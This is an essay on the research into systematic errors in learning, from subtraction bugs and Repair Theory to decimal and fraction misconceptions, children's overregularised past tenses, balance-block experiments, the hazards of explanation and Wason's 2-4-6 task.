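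## Records of errors in subtraction, decimals and past tenses

A written subtraction problem leaves far less room for misunderstanding than a question about the shape of the Earth, and a class can do twenty in a lesson. In the 1970s a group at the American research company Bolt Beranek and Newman began using pupils' written answers, without interviews, to work out what procedure each pupil was following. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) describes a boy whose teacher had thought for much of a school year that his arithmetic was random. Asked for the total length of a journey of 2,975 miles followed by another 1,828, he answered 3,191. Whenever the digits in a column came to ten or more, he wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the other digit. The teacher saw only the final answer and concluded that he had trouble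 with word problems as well.

Brown and colleagues thought teachers were wrong to blame such errors on carelessness. In their experience, "students are remarkably able procedure followers" who often follow the wrong procedure. They called a faulty procedure a bug, by analogy with computer programs. A bug is a precisely described variant of the correct procedure, and it can be used to predict the exact wrong answers a pupil will give. A slip, by contrast, is an unintended error, such as writing 3 for 7 − 5, which the pupil would correct on noticing it.

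### From answers to procedures

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton then automated the search for bugs. Their program, BUGGY, divided subtraction into small procedures, such as finding the difference in one column or borrowing from the next, and stored faulty versions of some of them. It could substitute a faulty version for the correct one, work through a test, and compare the results with a pupil's answers. In 1978 Brown and Burton reported using it on 20,000 test items from 1,300 pupils.

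Knowing that a pupil "has trouble with zeros" lets a teacher predict which problems the pupil will get wrong. Identifying the pupil's bug allows a prediction that is much easier to disprove, because it specifies the wrong answers too. For example, pupils with the bug Borrow-Across-Zero skip over a zero when they need to borrow and take from the next digit instead. They should answer 305 − 117 with 98, where the correct answer is 188, but get 315 − 117 right. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, accepted that a bug existed only if it could generate the answers to an entire test, which makes a chance match very unlikely.

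Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson point out in *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis* (1989) that the method's main weakness is that someone has to compile the library of bugs first. For subtraction, that meant identifying more than a hundred bugs. A program with a fixed library can find new combinations of bugs, but it can't recognise a bug that nobody has described. The library also doesn't explain why pupils have these bugs and not others.

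### Deleting a rule

Brown and Kurt VanLehn, by then at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, tried to supply that reason. They wrote out the correct subtraction procedure as twelve rules and deleted one at a time. Each deletion represents something the pupil never learned or has forgotten. The theory assumes that the pupil follows the remaining rules faithfully, which often leads to an impasse, a point where the next step is impossible. A computer program would halt there, but a pupil taking a test improvises. Brown and VanLehn call the improvised step a repair. It gets the pupil past the impasse, but the rule is still missing from the pupil's procedure.

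Take 52 − 17. The correct method borrows a ten from the 5, leaving 4, and turns the 2 into 12. A pupil without the borrowing rule treats the right-hand column like any other and has to take 7 from 2. The theory gives several ways out:

| Repair at 2 − 7 | Answer to 52 − 17 | Seen in pupils by 1980? |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the digits and take 2 from 7 | 45 | Yes |
| Write zero | 40 | Yes |
| Give up on the problem | None | Yes |
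| Skip the column | 4, with a blank after it | Yes |
| Add the digits | 49 | No |
| Copy the top digit | 42 | No |

People use these repairs in all sorts of difficulties, not only in arithmetic. They skip a step, give up, or try the same operation on different objects. Writing zero also has a sensible origin, because a child who has five apples and loses seven has none left.

In the theory, pupils reject any repair that would immediately violate a critic, which is Brown and VanLehn's term for a check that a pupil has probably picked up from watching a teacher work through examples. One critic rules out a blank in the middle of an answer, another rules out two digits in one column, and a third rules out reducing the same digit twice. Pupils can't look beyond a repair's immediate result, however, so a repair may lead straight to another impasse, which then needs a repair of its own.

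Some pupils skip a column when they need to borrow, which the theory's critic against blanks should prevent. Brown and VanLehn kept the critic anyway, because without it the theory also generated a procedure that experts considered absurd. They chose not to say that some pupils have the critic and others lack it, because a theory can be made to fit almost anything if its checks can be switched on or off for each case.

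The problem 52 − 17 is a poor choice for identifying a bug. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger gets 45, and so does one who adds ten to the 2 but never reduces the 5. A pupil who reduces the 5, forgets to add the ten and then subtracts 2 from 7 gets 35, which is the correct answer. Both coincidences occur because 12 − 7 and 7 − 2 are both 5. With 81 − 38, the same three procedures give 57, 53 and 47, in that order, and the correct answer is 43. A good diagnostic test therefore needs many carefully chosen problems.

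### A gap without an impasse

Sometimes a pupil who is missing a rule can still finish the problem with the remaining ones. In 207 − 128, the right-hand column needs a ten, but the next digit is zero. The correct procedure is to change the zero to 9 and then borrow from the 2, leaving 1. A pupil who lacks the second rule changes the zero to 9 but leaves the 2 as it is. The columns become 17 − 8, 9 − 2 and 2 − 1, which gives 179 instead of 79. The answer is a hundred too large because the pupil added nine tens and ten ones without taking a hundred from the 2.

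Every step the pupil takes in this problem is possible and belongs to the correct procedure. The pupil who met 2 − 7 knew that something had gone wrong, but nothing here alerts the pupil to the error unless they add 179 to 128 and see that the total is not 207. VanLehn notes that textbooks always teach borrowing across a zero as a whole, so a pupil who does half of it has probably been taught the other half too.

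The theory does not allow every deletion. If a pupil could lose the rule for ordinary borrowing but keep the special rule for zeros, that pupil would borrow correctly only from zeros. Brown and VanLehn ruled this out, reasoning that children learn the ordinary case first. They also stressed that deletion was only a convenient way to describe an incomplete procedure, not an account of how a pupil came to have one.

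### Testing Repair Theory

The theory generated 33 procedures. Of these, 21 were bugs that pupils were known to have, one was correct, one was absurd according to experts, and ten had not been observed. When Brown and VanLehn first ran the test, in September 1979, only 16 of the procedures were known bugs. The other five turned up in pupils' work over the next three months, which is better evidence for the theory than its match with errors that were already known.

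The theory accounted for fewer than a quarter of the 89 known bugs. Brown and VanLehn could roughly double that, to 43, by letting an impasse occur whenever a column had any of nine features, such as a zero on top. But they had chosen the nine features to fit the data, and the expanded theory generated about 180 procedures. The share of procedures that matched a known bug fell from nearly two-thirds to about a quarter. They left the extension out of the theory.

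*Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition* (VanLehn, 1983) tested a successor to the 1980 theory on tests taken by 1,147 pupils. VanLehn's computer model learned a procedure from the examples in a sequence of lessons and repaired it when it reached an impasse. The model generated 25 of the 76 bugs in these data, compared with 12 for the 1980 theory. It also generated 24 bugs that nobody had found in the data, seven of them absurd.

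The model's most impressive result was to predict bugs that people had missed. VanLehn and two other analysts had gone through the tests thoroughly and believed that few undiscovered bugs remained. To describe the model's output, VanLehn had to add more than forty new bugs to the library. When he searched the pupils' tests again with the longer list, he found six of the new bugs, two of them seven times each. One of the six, copying the top digit when the borrowing would have to come from a zero, had been among the ten unobserved predictions of 1980. In another, a pupil did only the units column. This appears to be the procedure that the experts had called absurd, so their judgement of what no child would do was not entirely reliable.

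### Lessons that fit two rules

Pupils learn a procedure mainly from worked examples, and VanLehn argued that some bugs come from examples that fit two rules equally well. Every American subtraction curriculum he knew of introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column next to the one that needs a ten is also the leftmost. A pupil may therefore learn to borrow from the next column or from the leftmost one, and both rules give correct answers until the class reaches three-column problems. Borrowing from the leftmost column then gives 166 for 365 − 109 instead of 256. Six of the 375 pupils with identifiable bugs had only this one.

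These pupils could not have learned from the early lessons that their rule was wrong. They had also reasonably assumed that the examples in a lesson are enough to show what the rule is. This is a form of the closure assumption, which is normally useful because a child who waited for every possible example would never learn to subtract.

The explanation fits the textbooks, but VanLehn did not vary the lessons to see whether the bug would go away. He also had to explain why he had never seen a pupil use a third rule, always borrowing from the tens column, which fits two-column problems just as well. A direct test has to control what learners see, as later experiments did with an invented number system called NewAbacus.

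### Bugs that change overnight

Some pupils followed one bug consistently through a test and a different one, just as consistently, a few days later. Brown and VanLehn call this bug migration, and report that the first data suggesting it shocked them. It suggests that these pupils' bugs were not settled beliefs, which should last from one day to the next.

Repair Theory explains this easily. A pupil who doesn't know how to borrow from a zero will reach the same impasse on both days but may repair it differently each time. In 404 − 187 (correct answer 217), skipping the step of reducing the zero gives 227, while borrowing from the 4 gives 127. The theory implies that a pupil may move between these two bugs, and Brown and VanLehn had seen this happen. It also implies that a pupil should not move from either of them to the bug that gives 207 − 128 = 179, because that bug involves no impasse.

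VanLehn later gave 67 pupils two closely matched tests on consecutive days, with no teaching in between:

| What happened over the two tests | Pupils |
|---|---|
| No errors on either day | 3 |
| Correct procedure on both days, with slips | 32 |
| The same bugs on both days | 3 |
| The same impasses, but different repairs | 12 |
| An impasse on one day that was absent on the other | 13 |
| Errors that could not be analysed | 4 |

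Some pupils in the two groups with changing errors also had stable bugs, but only three pupils had errors that were both systematic and completely stable. Twelve pupils got stuck in the same places but got past them in different ways. In the larger group, of thirteen, the impasses themselves appeared and disappeared, which the theory does not explain.

VanLehn says Repair Theory predicted migration before anyone had observed it, though the 1980 paper already mentions anecdotal cases. The theory did predict the pattern in advance, which was that bugs should change only into other repairs of the same impasse.

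Many pupils, then, consistently lacked a rule and improvised a wrong answer when they needed it. Telling such a pupil not to swap the digits would do little good, since the pupil would still be stuck at 2 − 7 and would have to improvise again. Other pupils do keep a bug. Brown and VanLehn found some with the same bug several months apart, and Benny still got .07 for .3 + .4 after weeks of individual teaching.

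### How common systematic errors are

How common systematic errors are depends a good deal on pupils' age and on whether one counts pupils or answers. VanLehn examined the tests of 134 third-graders by hand, late in the school year. Fourteen made no errors, and 61 knew the correct procedure and made only slips. Thirty-four had one or more bugs throughout the test, 14 switched between bugs, and VanLehn could not analyse the other 11. So about a third of the pupils made systematic errors. Early in third grade, more than half of pupils made them, mostly because they had not yet had all the lessons.

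An automatic analysis of 1,013 other pupils found bugs in 340 of them and failed to diagnose 377, usually because slips had obscured any pattern. Among all the pupils with identifiable bugs, 103 of 375 had the same single bug, which was taking the smaller digit from the larger. VanLehn counted 134 different bugs or combinations of bugs, 99 of which appeared in only one pupil each.

Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, counted answers rather than pupils, and found clear systematic mistakes in 13 per cent of the answers from about 300 pupils. This figure is not directly comparable with VanLehn's, since a pupil with a bug still gets many problems right. Their program searches for a combination of basic skills, such as adding two digits or moving to the next column, that would produce the pupil's answers, without relying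 on a library of known bugs. It reproduced 86 per cent of the systematic mistakes. The researchers then found that just over half matched a known misconception exactly.

Much larger collections now exist, but they contain less information about each pupil. The British education company Eedi has labelled 36,000 wrong options in 12,000 multiple-choice questions with the misconception each might reveal, and has collected more than four million responses. According to Eedi's *What do 4 million students' responses tell us about mathematical understanding?*, the belief that one always subtracts the smaller number from the larger also appears when pupils subtract decimals and when they calculate in standard form, where numbers are written with powers of ten. If this is one belief and not several similar ones, a bug from the early years of school can survive into much more advanced work.

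Eedi also looks for chains in which one misconception leads to another. In one, pupils who do not understand the word "multiple" confuse multiples with factors, so they do not know what a prime number is and end up believing that 1 is prime. This would be a clear case of a false premise affecting what a pupil learns later, but the evidence for it is fairly weak. A machine-learning model proposes the links and teachers check them in a survey, which may show that the links are plausible but not that one error caused the next. A pupil who guesses also gets the same label as one who holds the misconception, because a single choice among four options can't separate a bug from a slip the way twenty worked answers can.

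### Which decimal is larger?

Comparing two decimals takes no calculation, so it shows a pupil's rule more directly than subtraction does. In *Conceptual Bases of Arithmetic Errors* (1989), Resnick, Nesher and colleagues studied how children in the United States, Israel and France compared decimals. Some children thought that a decimal with more digits was always larger, which would make 0.36 larger than 0.5. Others thought that a decimal with fewer digits was always larger, which would make 0.5 larger than 0.75.

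Each of these rules starts from something true. Among whole numbers, the one with more digits is always larger, so 36 is more than 5. A child who reads the digits after the point as a whole number is extending a rule that had never failed before. The opposite rule starts from the fact that hundredths are smaller than tenths. A child who knows this may decide that any number of hundredths is less than any number of tenths, ignoring how many there are of each. Resnick and colleagues found this second rule far less often among the French children, whose schools taught decimals before fractions. This is what one would expect if children build the rule from what they know about fractions.

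A third group in their study used the first rule but made an exception for a zero right after the decimal point. These children knew that 3.07 is less than 3.2 but still thought that 3.17 was more than 3.2. They had added a correct fact to the wrong rule, so they got more answers right without giving up the rule.

| Comparison | Correct choice | "Longer is larger" | "Shorter is larger" |
|---|---|---|---|
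| 0.4 or 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 or 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.36 or 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.5 |

When two decimals have the same number of places, both rules normally give the right answer. Prices almost always have two places, so a child could compare them for years without noticing a problem. On a test with equal numbers of the second and third kinds of comparison, a child using either rule would score 50 per cent. A teacher who looked only at the total would think both children were guessing, though each had followed a rule every time.

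Vicki Steinle and Kaye Stacey followed more than 3,000 pupils in Melbourne, from grade 4 to grade 10, with a test designed to tell these rules apart. "Longer is larger" was common among the younger pupils and became much rarer with age. "Shorter is larger" did not fade in the same way, and a noticeable minority of pupils still followed it in secondary school. This may be partly because they can defend it with a correct fact about tenths and hundredths.

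### Fractions and the wrong complete procedure

The children with decimal rules applied knowledge from one area to another where it failed, rather than getting stuck and improvising. In 2017 David Braithwaite, Aryn Pyke and Robert Siegler made this the main source of error in a computer model of fraction arithmetic called FARRA, short for Fraction Arithmetic Reflects Rules and Associations. A pupil adding 2/5 and 1/5 correctly keeps the denominator of 5 and gets 3/5. If the same pupil keeps the 5 when multiplying 2/5 by 1/5, the result is 2/5 instead of 2/25. A pupil can make this error without missing any rule, by using a complete procedure that works for another kind of problem.

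In the FARRA model, practice determines which procedure a pupil chooses. Braithwaite, Sprague and Siegler report in *Towards a Unified Theory of Rational Number Arithmetic* that multiplications of two fractions with the same denominator made up 1 per cent of the fraction problems in the textbooks they analysed, while those with different denominators made up 29 per cent. Sixth- and eighth-graders in an earlier study got 37 per cent of the first kind right and 58 per cent of the second. This difference is hard to explain by missing rules, because the correct method is the same in both cases. FARRA explains it easily, since pupils nearly always see matching denominators in addition and subtraction. On 14 of the 16 problems in that study, the model's most frequent wrong answer was also the children's.

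Braithwaite and colleagues then tested the same ideas on decimals. They asked 92 children in sixth and eighth grade to think aloud while solving six additions and six multiplications. Of the errors, 70 per cent involved a method suited to the other operation or to whole numbers, such as lining up the right-hand digits of 0.826 and 0.12 before adding them. Another 21 per cent came from carrying out a suitable method badly. The 70 per cent figure may somewhat overstate support for the theory, because the researchers inferred the method from the layout of the numbers or the number of decimal places in the answer. A child who had forgotten where to put the point in a multiplication could count as having used the rule for addition.

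Of the children, 47 per cent consistently used suitable methods, and 21 per cent mixed methods within each operation. Another 29 per cent mostly used one method for both operations, with 25 per cent using the addition method and 4 per cent the multiplication method. Benny, who counted decimal places whether he was multiplying or adding, was therefore unusual. Children who relied on one method still got 53 per cent of the problems right, because their method was correct for one of the two operations. They rated their confidence at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.4 for the children who used suitable methods and got 83 per cent right.

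Many of these children knew enough to catch their own mistakes. A common error in earlier studies was 5.1 + .46 = .97, which makes the total smaller than one of the numbers added. Yet when asked whether a sum such as 6 + 0.182 was greater than 6, sixth- and eighth-graders said yes 95 per cent of the time. In the study by Braithwaite and colleagues, children mentioned ideas such as the size of an answer or place value on only 6 per cent of the problems they calculated. When they had to explain solutions, the children who relied on one method drew on such ideas in 53 per cent of cases, about as often as those who consistently used correct methods. These children seem to have had the knowledge but seen no reason to use it in routine calculations.

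FARRA and Repair Theory compete to explain particular errors, but pupils may well both overgeneralise and make repairs. Taking the smaller digit from the larger could be a repair at an impasse, or a habit from addition, where the order of the digits makes no difference. Getting 179 for 207 − 128 is harder to trace to another operation, and Brown and VanLehn thought overgeneralisation was too weak to explain many of the bugs they had found. Braithwaite and Siegler used both mechanisms in an earlier version of FARRA, described in *A Cognitive Model of Fraction Arithmetic*, and found that the two together could explain most of the errors observed in all four operations. *A Unified Model of Arithmetic* later extended FARRA to whole numbers, where Repair Theory began.

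### "Goed" and "foots"

Young children learning English say "went" and "feet", and some later begin to also say "goed" and "foots". They almost certainly did not copy these words from adults. The usual explanation is that they have learned to add -ed for the past and -s for the plural, and apply these rules to exceptions. Linguists call such forms overregularisations.

Marcus, Pinker and colleagues (1992), in *Overregularization in Language Acquisition*, examined 11,521 past-tense forms of irregular verbs in the recorded speech of 83 children. Errors such as "goed" are well known, but they were rare, with a median rate of 2.5 per cent. The rate stayed roughly constant from the age of two into the school years, and the wrong forms never replaced the correct ones. In a 1995 study of ten children, Gary Marcus found an average error rate of 8.5 per cent for plurals.

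The timing links the errors to the rule. Children used irregular past tenses correctly for an extended period before their first mistake. The mistakes began at about the time they started to mark regular verbs reliably, saying "walked" where they had often said "walk". A child who has memorised "went" without knowing the rule can fail to produce it but cannot say "goed". Children's use of irregular past tenses therefore gets slightly worse because they have learned something true about English.

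Marcus and colleagues think that children know the exceptions all along. In their account, a child who remembers "went" uses it, and this blocks the rule of adding -ed. When memory fails for a moment, nothing blocks the rule and the child says "goed". This would explain why correct and incorrect forms of the same verb occur side by side in one child's speech, and why children made fewer errors on the irregular forms that their parents used more often. The child doesn't get stuck and so notice the error, because -ed can be added to any verb, just as a pupil who has changed a zero to 9 can carry on subtracting.

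"Goed" is therefore a less serious error than "longer is larger". The pupil with the decimal rule has a false belief and will get every comparison that depends on it wrong. The child who says "goed" has a sound rule but an unreliable memory for its exceptions, which more practice at remembering them will correct. Until then, the child gets about one irregular past tense in forty wrong by applying the rule, but can also use it to form the past tense of every new regular verb.

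## Experiments in which learners have only part of the rule

VanLehn could not control which examples the pupils he studied had seen. An experimenter can control this by inventing something for people to learn and showing them only part of it.

### An invented number system

In *Arithmetic procedures are induced from examples*, VanLehn (1985) rejected what he called the "folk" model of learning arithmetic, in which pupils understand the teacher's explanation and then apply it. He argued that they generalise from worked examples instead. If he was right, a pupil's systematic errors should depend on which examples the pupil saw.

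In 1995 Talia Ben-Zeev tested the idea on adults using NewAbacus, a number system none of them could have seen before. It is a written version of the abacus. After participants learned how the system works, Ben-Zeev divided them into groups and gave each person an example of only one part of the method for adding. They all then solved problems of familiar and unfamiliar types.

A simpler written abacus, made up here for illustration, shows how the part of a rule that a learner has seen can shape the error. Each column of a Japanese abacus has one bead worth five and four beads worth one. In the written version, each column becomes two digits, the first for the value of the five bead and the second for the ones, so 3 is 03, 4 is 04, 6 is 51 and 8 is 53. A learner who sees only 51 + 02 = 53, which is 6 + 2 = 8, could infer the rule "add the digits in each place", which fits this example. For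 03 + 04 the same rule gives 07, which isn't a valid number here because the ones digit can't go above four. The right answer is 52, since five ones must be replaced by a five. A learner who notices the problem might carry a 1, as in ordinary addition, and write 12.

Someone who has seen only 03 + 04 = 52 knows about the exchange but hasn't seen it happen when there is already a five. Asked for 53 + 04, which is 8 + 4, they may replace the old five with the new one and write 52 again. That total is 7, which is less than the 8 they started with.

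Ben-Zeev called these systematic errors "rational errors". Her participants' answers and a computational analysis both supported the view that such errors come from generalising wrongly from examples. Because she chose the examples each group saw, she could link them to the errors without guessing what participants had been taught before. Past arithmetic still affected that link, because adults bring years of ordinary addition to any new number system.

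### Blocks that do not balance in the middle

Children can learn a partial rule about balance without being taught, because rulers, planks and most toy bricks balance in the middle. *If you want to get ahead, get a theory* (Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder, 1974) describes how children in Geneva applied that rule to blocks it did not fit.

The children, aged four and a half to nine and a half, had to balance blocks of 15 or 30 centimetres across a metal bar one centimetre wide. Some blocks had their weight spread evenly, some had a second block glued visibly to one end, and others had metal hidden inside one end. If a 30-centimetre block weighs 100 grams and hides another 100 grams centred two centimetres from one end, it will balance 6.5 centimetres from its middle. Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder give their sample as 67 children, but they also report seeing 44 children in the first phase and 23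 of them again about a year later, so the 67 probably counts interviews.

Many of the four- to six-year-olds began by putting a block on the bar at any point and letting go. When it fell, they tried again and pushed down hard above the point of contact, as if a finger could fasten it like a nail. By pushing, they gradually discovered that the block had properties of its own. They then tried it lengthwise, widthwise and on end, and sometimes kept exploring after they had succeeded.

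Bonawitz, van Schijndel and colleagues summarize the 1974 results in *Children balance theories and evidence in exploration, explanation, and learning* (2012). Children under six could balance evenly and unevenly weighted blocks equally well after several attempts. At around six, children came to believe that a block balances at its middle. They then balanced even blocks on the first attempt but failed with uneven ones, even after repeated attempts, because they kept trying to balance them at the middle. Seven- and eight-year-olds took weight into account and usually balanced both kinds right away.

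The six-year-olds could feel a block tipping as well as the younger children could, but Karmiloff-Smith and Inhelder distinguished two ways a child might interpret the fall. A child who only wants the block to stay up takes it as a reason to try somewhere else, while a child with a theory thinks something has gone wrong with a placement that ought to work. The researchers noted that such a child could also count a successful balance away from the middle as a failure, because it contradicted the theory.

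This is good evidence that gaining a belief can make someone worse at a task for a while, but weaker evidence about intelligence. The children differed in age, and the experimenters hadn't assigned which of them would hold the theory. Twenty-two of the children also built toy railway circuits, and a child who treated failures as a challenge to a theory in one task might treat them simply as failures in the other. That would be surprising if the difference came from the child's general ability.

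### A magnet to blame

Bonawitz and colleagues studied how children respond to evidence against their theory. They first asked each child to balance three uneven blocks, catching each block before the child could see whether the attempt had worked. Of 95 six- and seven-year-olds, 32 consistently tried to balance the blocks at the middle and 28 consistently chose a point towards the heavy end. The researchers left out the other 35, who were inconsistent. Another 31 children, aged four and five, were included as a group without a settled theory.

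An experimenter then seemed to balance an uneven block on a stand, either at its middle or at its true balance point. A hidden magnet held it up in both cases. The child had one minute to play with this block or with a new toy. Six- and seven-year-olds spent longer on the block when it contradicted what they believed:

| Child's theory | Block apparently balanced at the middle | Block balanced at its true balance point |
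|---|---|---|
| Blocks balance in the middle | 24 seconds | 33 seconds |
| Blocks balance according to weight | 38 seconds | 25 seconds |

So the children noticed the conflict and looked into it, and most of them found the magnet. Of those with the correct theory, 71 per cent mentioned the magnet when the block had stayed up at its middle, but only 14 per cent did when it had stayed up where they expected, although the magnet was holding it up both times. Other children doubted their own senses. One suggested that if this was the middle, the two sides must somehow weigh the same.

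Children with the middle theory mentioned the magnet about equally often in both cases, perhaps because finding it was exciting. In a second experiment, the researchers therefore told 32 such children about magnets beforehand and gave them no time to play. Of these children, 63 per cent mentioned the magnet when the block contradicted their theory, compared with 13 or 19 per cent when it agreed (the paper gives both figures). Children with the true theory and children with the false one defended their theories in the same way, so having a ready explanation for conflicting evidence is not a sign that a belief is wrong.

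In a third experiment, the researchers took this explanation away by giving 32 children with the middle theory a block that no magnet was holding up. For 16 of them, the block balanced only at its true balance point, well away from the middle, and ten of these children placed the next block correctly. For the other 16, a hidden weight made the block balance in the middle, and none of them placed the next block correctly.

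In the first experiment, six of the 16 children who had the middle theory and saw evidence against it had also changed their placement. The difference between six and ten could easily be chance. All six were among the eight children who had tried the block at its middle while playing and seen it fall, which the magnet could not explain. None of the other eight, who had seen only what the magnet could explain, changed. But the children's own play determined which group they were in, and a child who tests the middle may already have doubts about the theory.

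The results are more hopeful than those from Geneva, where children of about the same age went on failing. After one minute with one block, most of the children changed where they put the next one. Bonawitz and colleagues caution that a new prediction may not mean a new belief, and each child placed only one block afterwards. The children without a settled theory also learned from what they saw, whether or not it was true. After watching a block apparently balance at its middle, 15 of 16 put the next one there, compared with 10 of 15 who had seen one balance elsewhere.

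### When explaining makes learning worse

Children bring their own theories to a task about balance. To test whether reasoning itself can produce a mistaken generalisation, an experimenter has to make some people reason more than others about the same material. *The Hazards of Explanation* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments that did this.

In the first experiment, 240 people, mostly students at Berkeley, learned to sort ten imaginary vehicles into two categories, Dax and Kez. Each vehicle had a different colour, a feature suited to a hot or a cold climate, and three irrelevant features such as its number of doors. Daxes might have treads or heavy insulation, while Kezes might drive in jungles. A person could memorise the ten colours or notice one pattern about climate.

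The pattern had no exceptions for half of the participants. For the other half, the researchers swapped the climate features of a different Dax and Kez in every round, so climate indicated the wrong category for two of the ten vehicles. Colour was always reliable. After each guess, participants saw the right answer and had seven seconds to study the vehicle. During this time, half of the participants had to explain aloud why it might belong to its category, and the other half had to say what they were thinking. They continued until they sorted all ten vehicles correctly or had completed 15 rounds.

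In the second experiment, 164 participants learned which of ten individuals often gave to charity. Each individual had a name and photograph. Age and personality each predicted who gave often, either for all ten individuals or with two exceptions. One group of participants explained each individual's behaviour during the task, while the other expected to explain it later. Both groups had five rounds.

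The table gives the effect of explaining as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two groups' averages in units of the standard deviation.

| Task | Pattern without exceptions | Pattern with exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting vehicles | Slightly faster, but possibly by chance (*d* = 0.26) | Slower (*d* = 0.38) |
| Learning who gives to charity | No clear effect (*d* = 0.08) | More errors (*d* = 0.54) |

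These are small to medium effects. If learning times followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.38 would make the average explainer slower than about 65 per cent of those who only thought aloud. The difference in final success was easier to see. When there were exceptions, 52 per cent of the explainers never sorted all the vehicles correctly, compared with 25 per cent of the other group.

Williams and colleagues think that this happens because a good explanation shows how a case fits a general pattern. "It is a Dax because it is built for the cold" sounds much better than "It is a Dax because it is blue", which hardly explains anything, even though colour would have identified every vehicle correctly. Results from tests after the vehicle task are consistent with this: explainers knew the climate features better than the other group (*d* = 0.40) and the colours worse (*d* = 0.31). The same trade-off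 appeared when the pattern was perfect, but it did no harm in that case.

In the charity task, explainers made significantly more errors than the other group on the exceptions, even in the fifth round, after the right answer had appeared four times. They did no better on the people who fitted the patterns. Williams and colleagues suggest that when an exception ruled out a pattern based on age, these participants switched to one based on personality, and back again, without giving up on patterns. The evidence that explaining increased errors mainly on the exceptions is borderline (*p* = 0.054).

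One control group thought aloud, so talking alone can't account for the explainers' slower learning of the vehicles. The other expected to explain later and so had the same reason to believe that an explanation existed, which means that belief alone can't account for it either. However, a computer error destroyed nearly all the recordings, so the researchers could not check what participants had said. Participants also had only seven seconds per vehicle, so explaining may have left less time to rehearse the colours, whatever the explainers said about the climate.

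Explaining often helps learners, though. In earlier experiments, reported in *The Role of Explanation in Discovery and Generalization*, Williams and Lombrozo found that it made people more likely to discover a pattern that covered a broad range of cases, even when a different pattern was easier to see. Williams and colleagues expect explaining to do little when good teaching has already supplied the general rule, or when learners know too little to think of one. Sorting the vehicles by climate is also a simple rule that gets eight in ten right, and ignoring the two exceptions would be sensible if they were errors in the data. Exceptions are less common in school mathematics than in invented categories, so looking for a general rule there may well help more than it hurts.

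This experiment is the most direct test described here of whether more reasoning can make things worse, because groups given the same material differed by design only in whether they were told to explain. It shows that extra reasoning can lead people to extend a pattern too far. But the people who explained were no more able than the others, so the experiment does not show that intelligence has this effect.

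### The 2-4-6 task

Participants who explained the vehicles were shown the exceptions. In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960), people chose their own evidence, and many never came across an exception.

Wason told 29 psychology students in London that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a simple rule. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and the students had to find it by writing down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each. Wason told them whether each set followed the rule. They could take as long as they liked within a session of about 45 minutes, and were to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident of it.

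Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never announced any. The most common first guess was numbers that increase by two. Students whose first announcement was wrong had tried fewer than four sets on average before making it, compared with eight for those who got it right. In 18 of the 22 wrong first announcements, the rule included the idea behind the student's first set.

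One 25-year-old woman started with even numbers that increased by two, as most people did. She then tried a gap of four, a reversed order, uneven gaps and finally odd numbers. Only the reversed set broke the rule, and she found the rule after nine minutes. A 19-year-old tried 8, 10, 12, then 14, 16, 18, then 20, 22, 24 and 1, 3, 5, and announced that two is added each time. Told that this was wrong, she proposed that the middle number is the average of the other two, then that the gaps are equal, and then that the same number is added each time. All the sets she tried for these later rules had equal gaps, so she was changing the wording more than the idea. She found the rule after 17 minutes, when she tried 1, 4, 9.

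Three students repeated a single rule in new words like this. Wason compared them to someone who blames a failed spell on its pronunciation. After he told students that a rule was wrong, the next set they tried still fitted that rule in 16 of 31 cases.

He considered other explanations for the first wrong guess. The real rule may seem too trivial to mention, or people who know number puzzles from intelligence tests may reasonably assume that only one rule can fit the given numbers. This closure assumption can't explain why nine students announced a second wrong rule, since they had already learned that more than one rule could fit. Ten of the 13 students with a single wrong announcement found the right rule on their next attempt, so one correction was often enough.

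Wason thought that a readiness to test one's own ideas depends on a willingness to be disappointed as well as on intelligence, but he measured neither. None of the 11 first-year students got the rule right on the first try, while six of the 18 older students did. Training in scientific method could explain the difference, but the groups are too small to support a firm conclusion.

### When testing a rule with examples that fit it makes sense

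Psychologists often cite the 2-4-6 task as evidence of confirmation bias, a tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that this description confuses looking for support with making a positive test, which examines a case that should have the property in question if the guess is right. A person can make a positive test in the hope of being proved wrong, and the result may well show that the guess is wrong.

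Whether it can do so depends on how the guess relates to the truth. Suppose the guess is "numbers that increase by two":

| True rule | Can a set that fits the guess expose the error? | Can a set that does not fit it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers (broader than the guess) | No | Yes: 2, 4, 7 follows the rule |
| Three even numbers (overlaps with the guess) | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the rule | Yes: 4, 6, 2 follows the rule |
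| Consecutive even numbers (narrower than the guess) | Yes: 1, 3, 5 breaks the rule | No |

Wason chose a rule for which positive tests can never reveal the mistake. If he had instead chosen consecutive even numbers, someone who tested only sets they expected to fail would have kept a false belief.

People usually don't know which of these situations they are in, so Klayman and Ha asked which kind of test is more likely to expose an error on average. Let *p* be the proportion of all cases that have the property, and assume that the guess picks out about the same proportion. Then:

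chance that a positive test exposes an error = chance that a negative test does × (1 − *p*)/*p*

When *p* is below one half, the multiplier is above 1, so positive tests are more likely to find an error. For example, a disease might affect 100 people in a population of 10,000, and a theory might identify 100 people as having it, 60 of them correctly. An investigator who examines one of the people identified, chosen at random, has a 40 per cent chance of finding an error. The theory also misses 40 patients among the other 9,900 people, so examining one of them at random has only a 0.4 per cent chance. The positive test is 99 times as likely to find an error. Most things people try to explain or predict are absent more often than present, which makes positive testing a sensible habit.

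In the 2-4-6 task, the students' first guess, that the numbers increase by two, is much narrower than the rule, which allows any increasing numbers. Using whole numbers from 1 to 100, 161,700 sets of three follow the rule, but only 96 of them fit the guess. A set chosen at random from outside the guess would follow the rule, and so expose the mistake, about one time in six. Ten such sets would expose it about 83 per cent of the time. The students' habit was sound, but it did not suit a guess this narrow.

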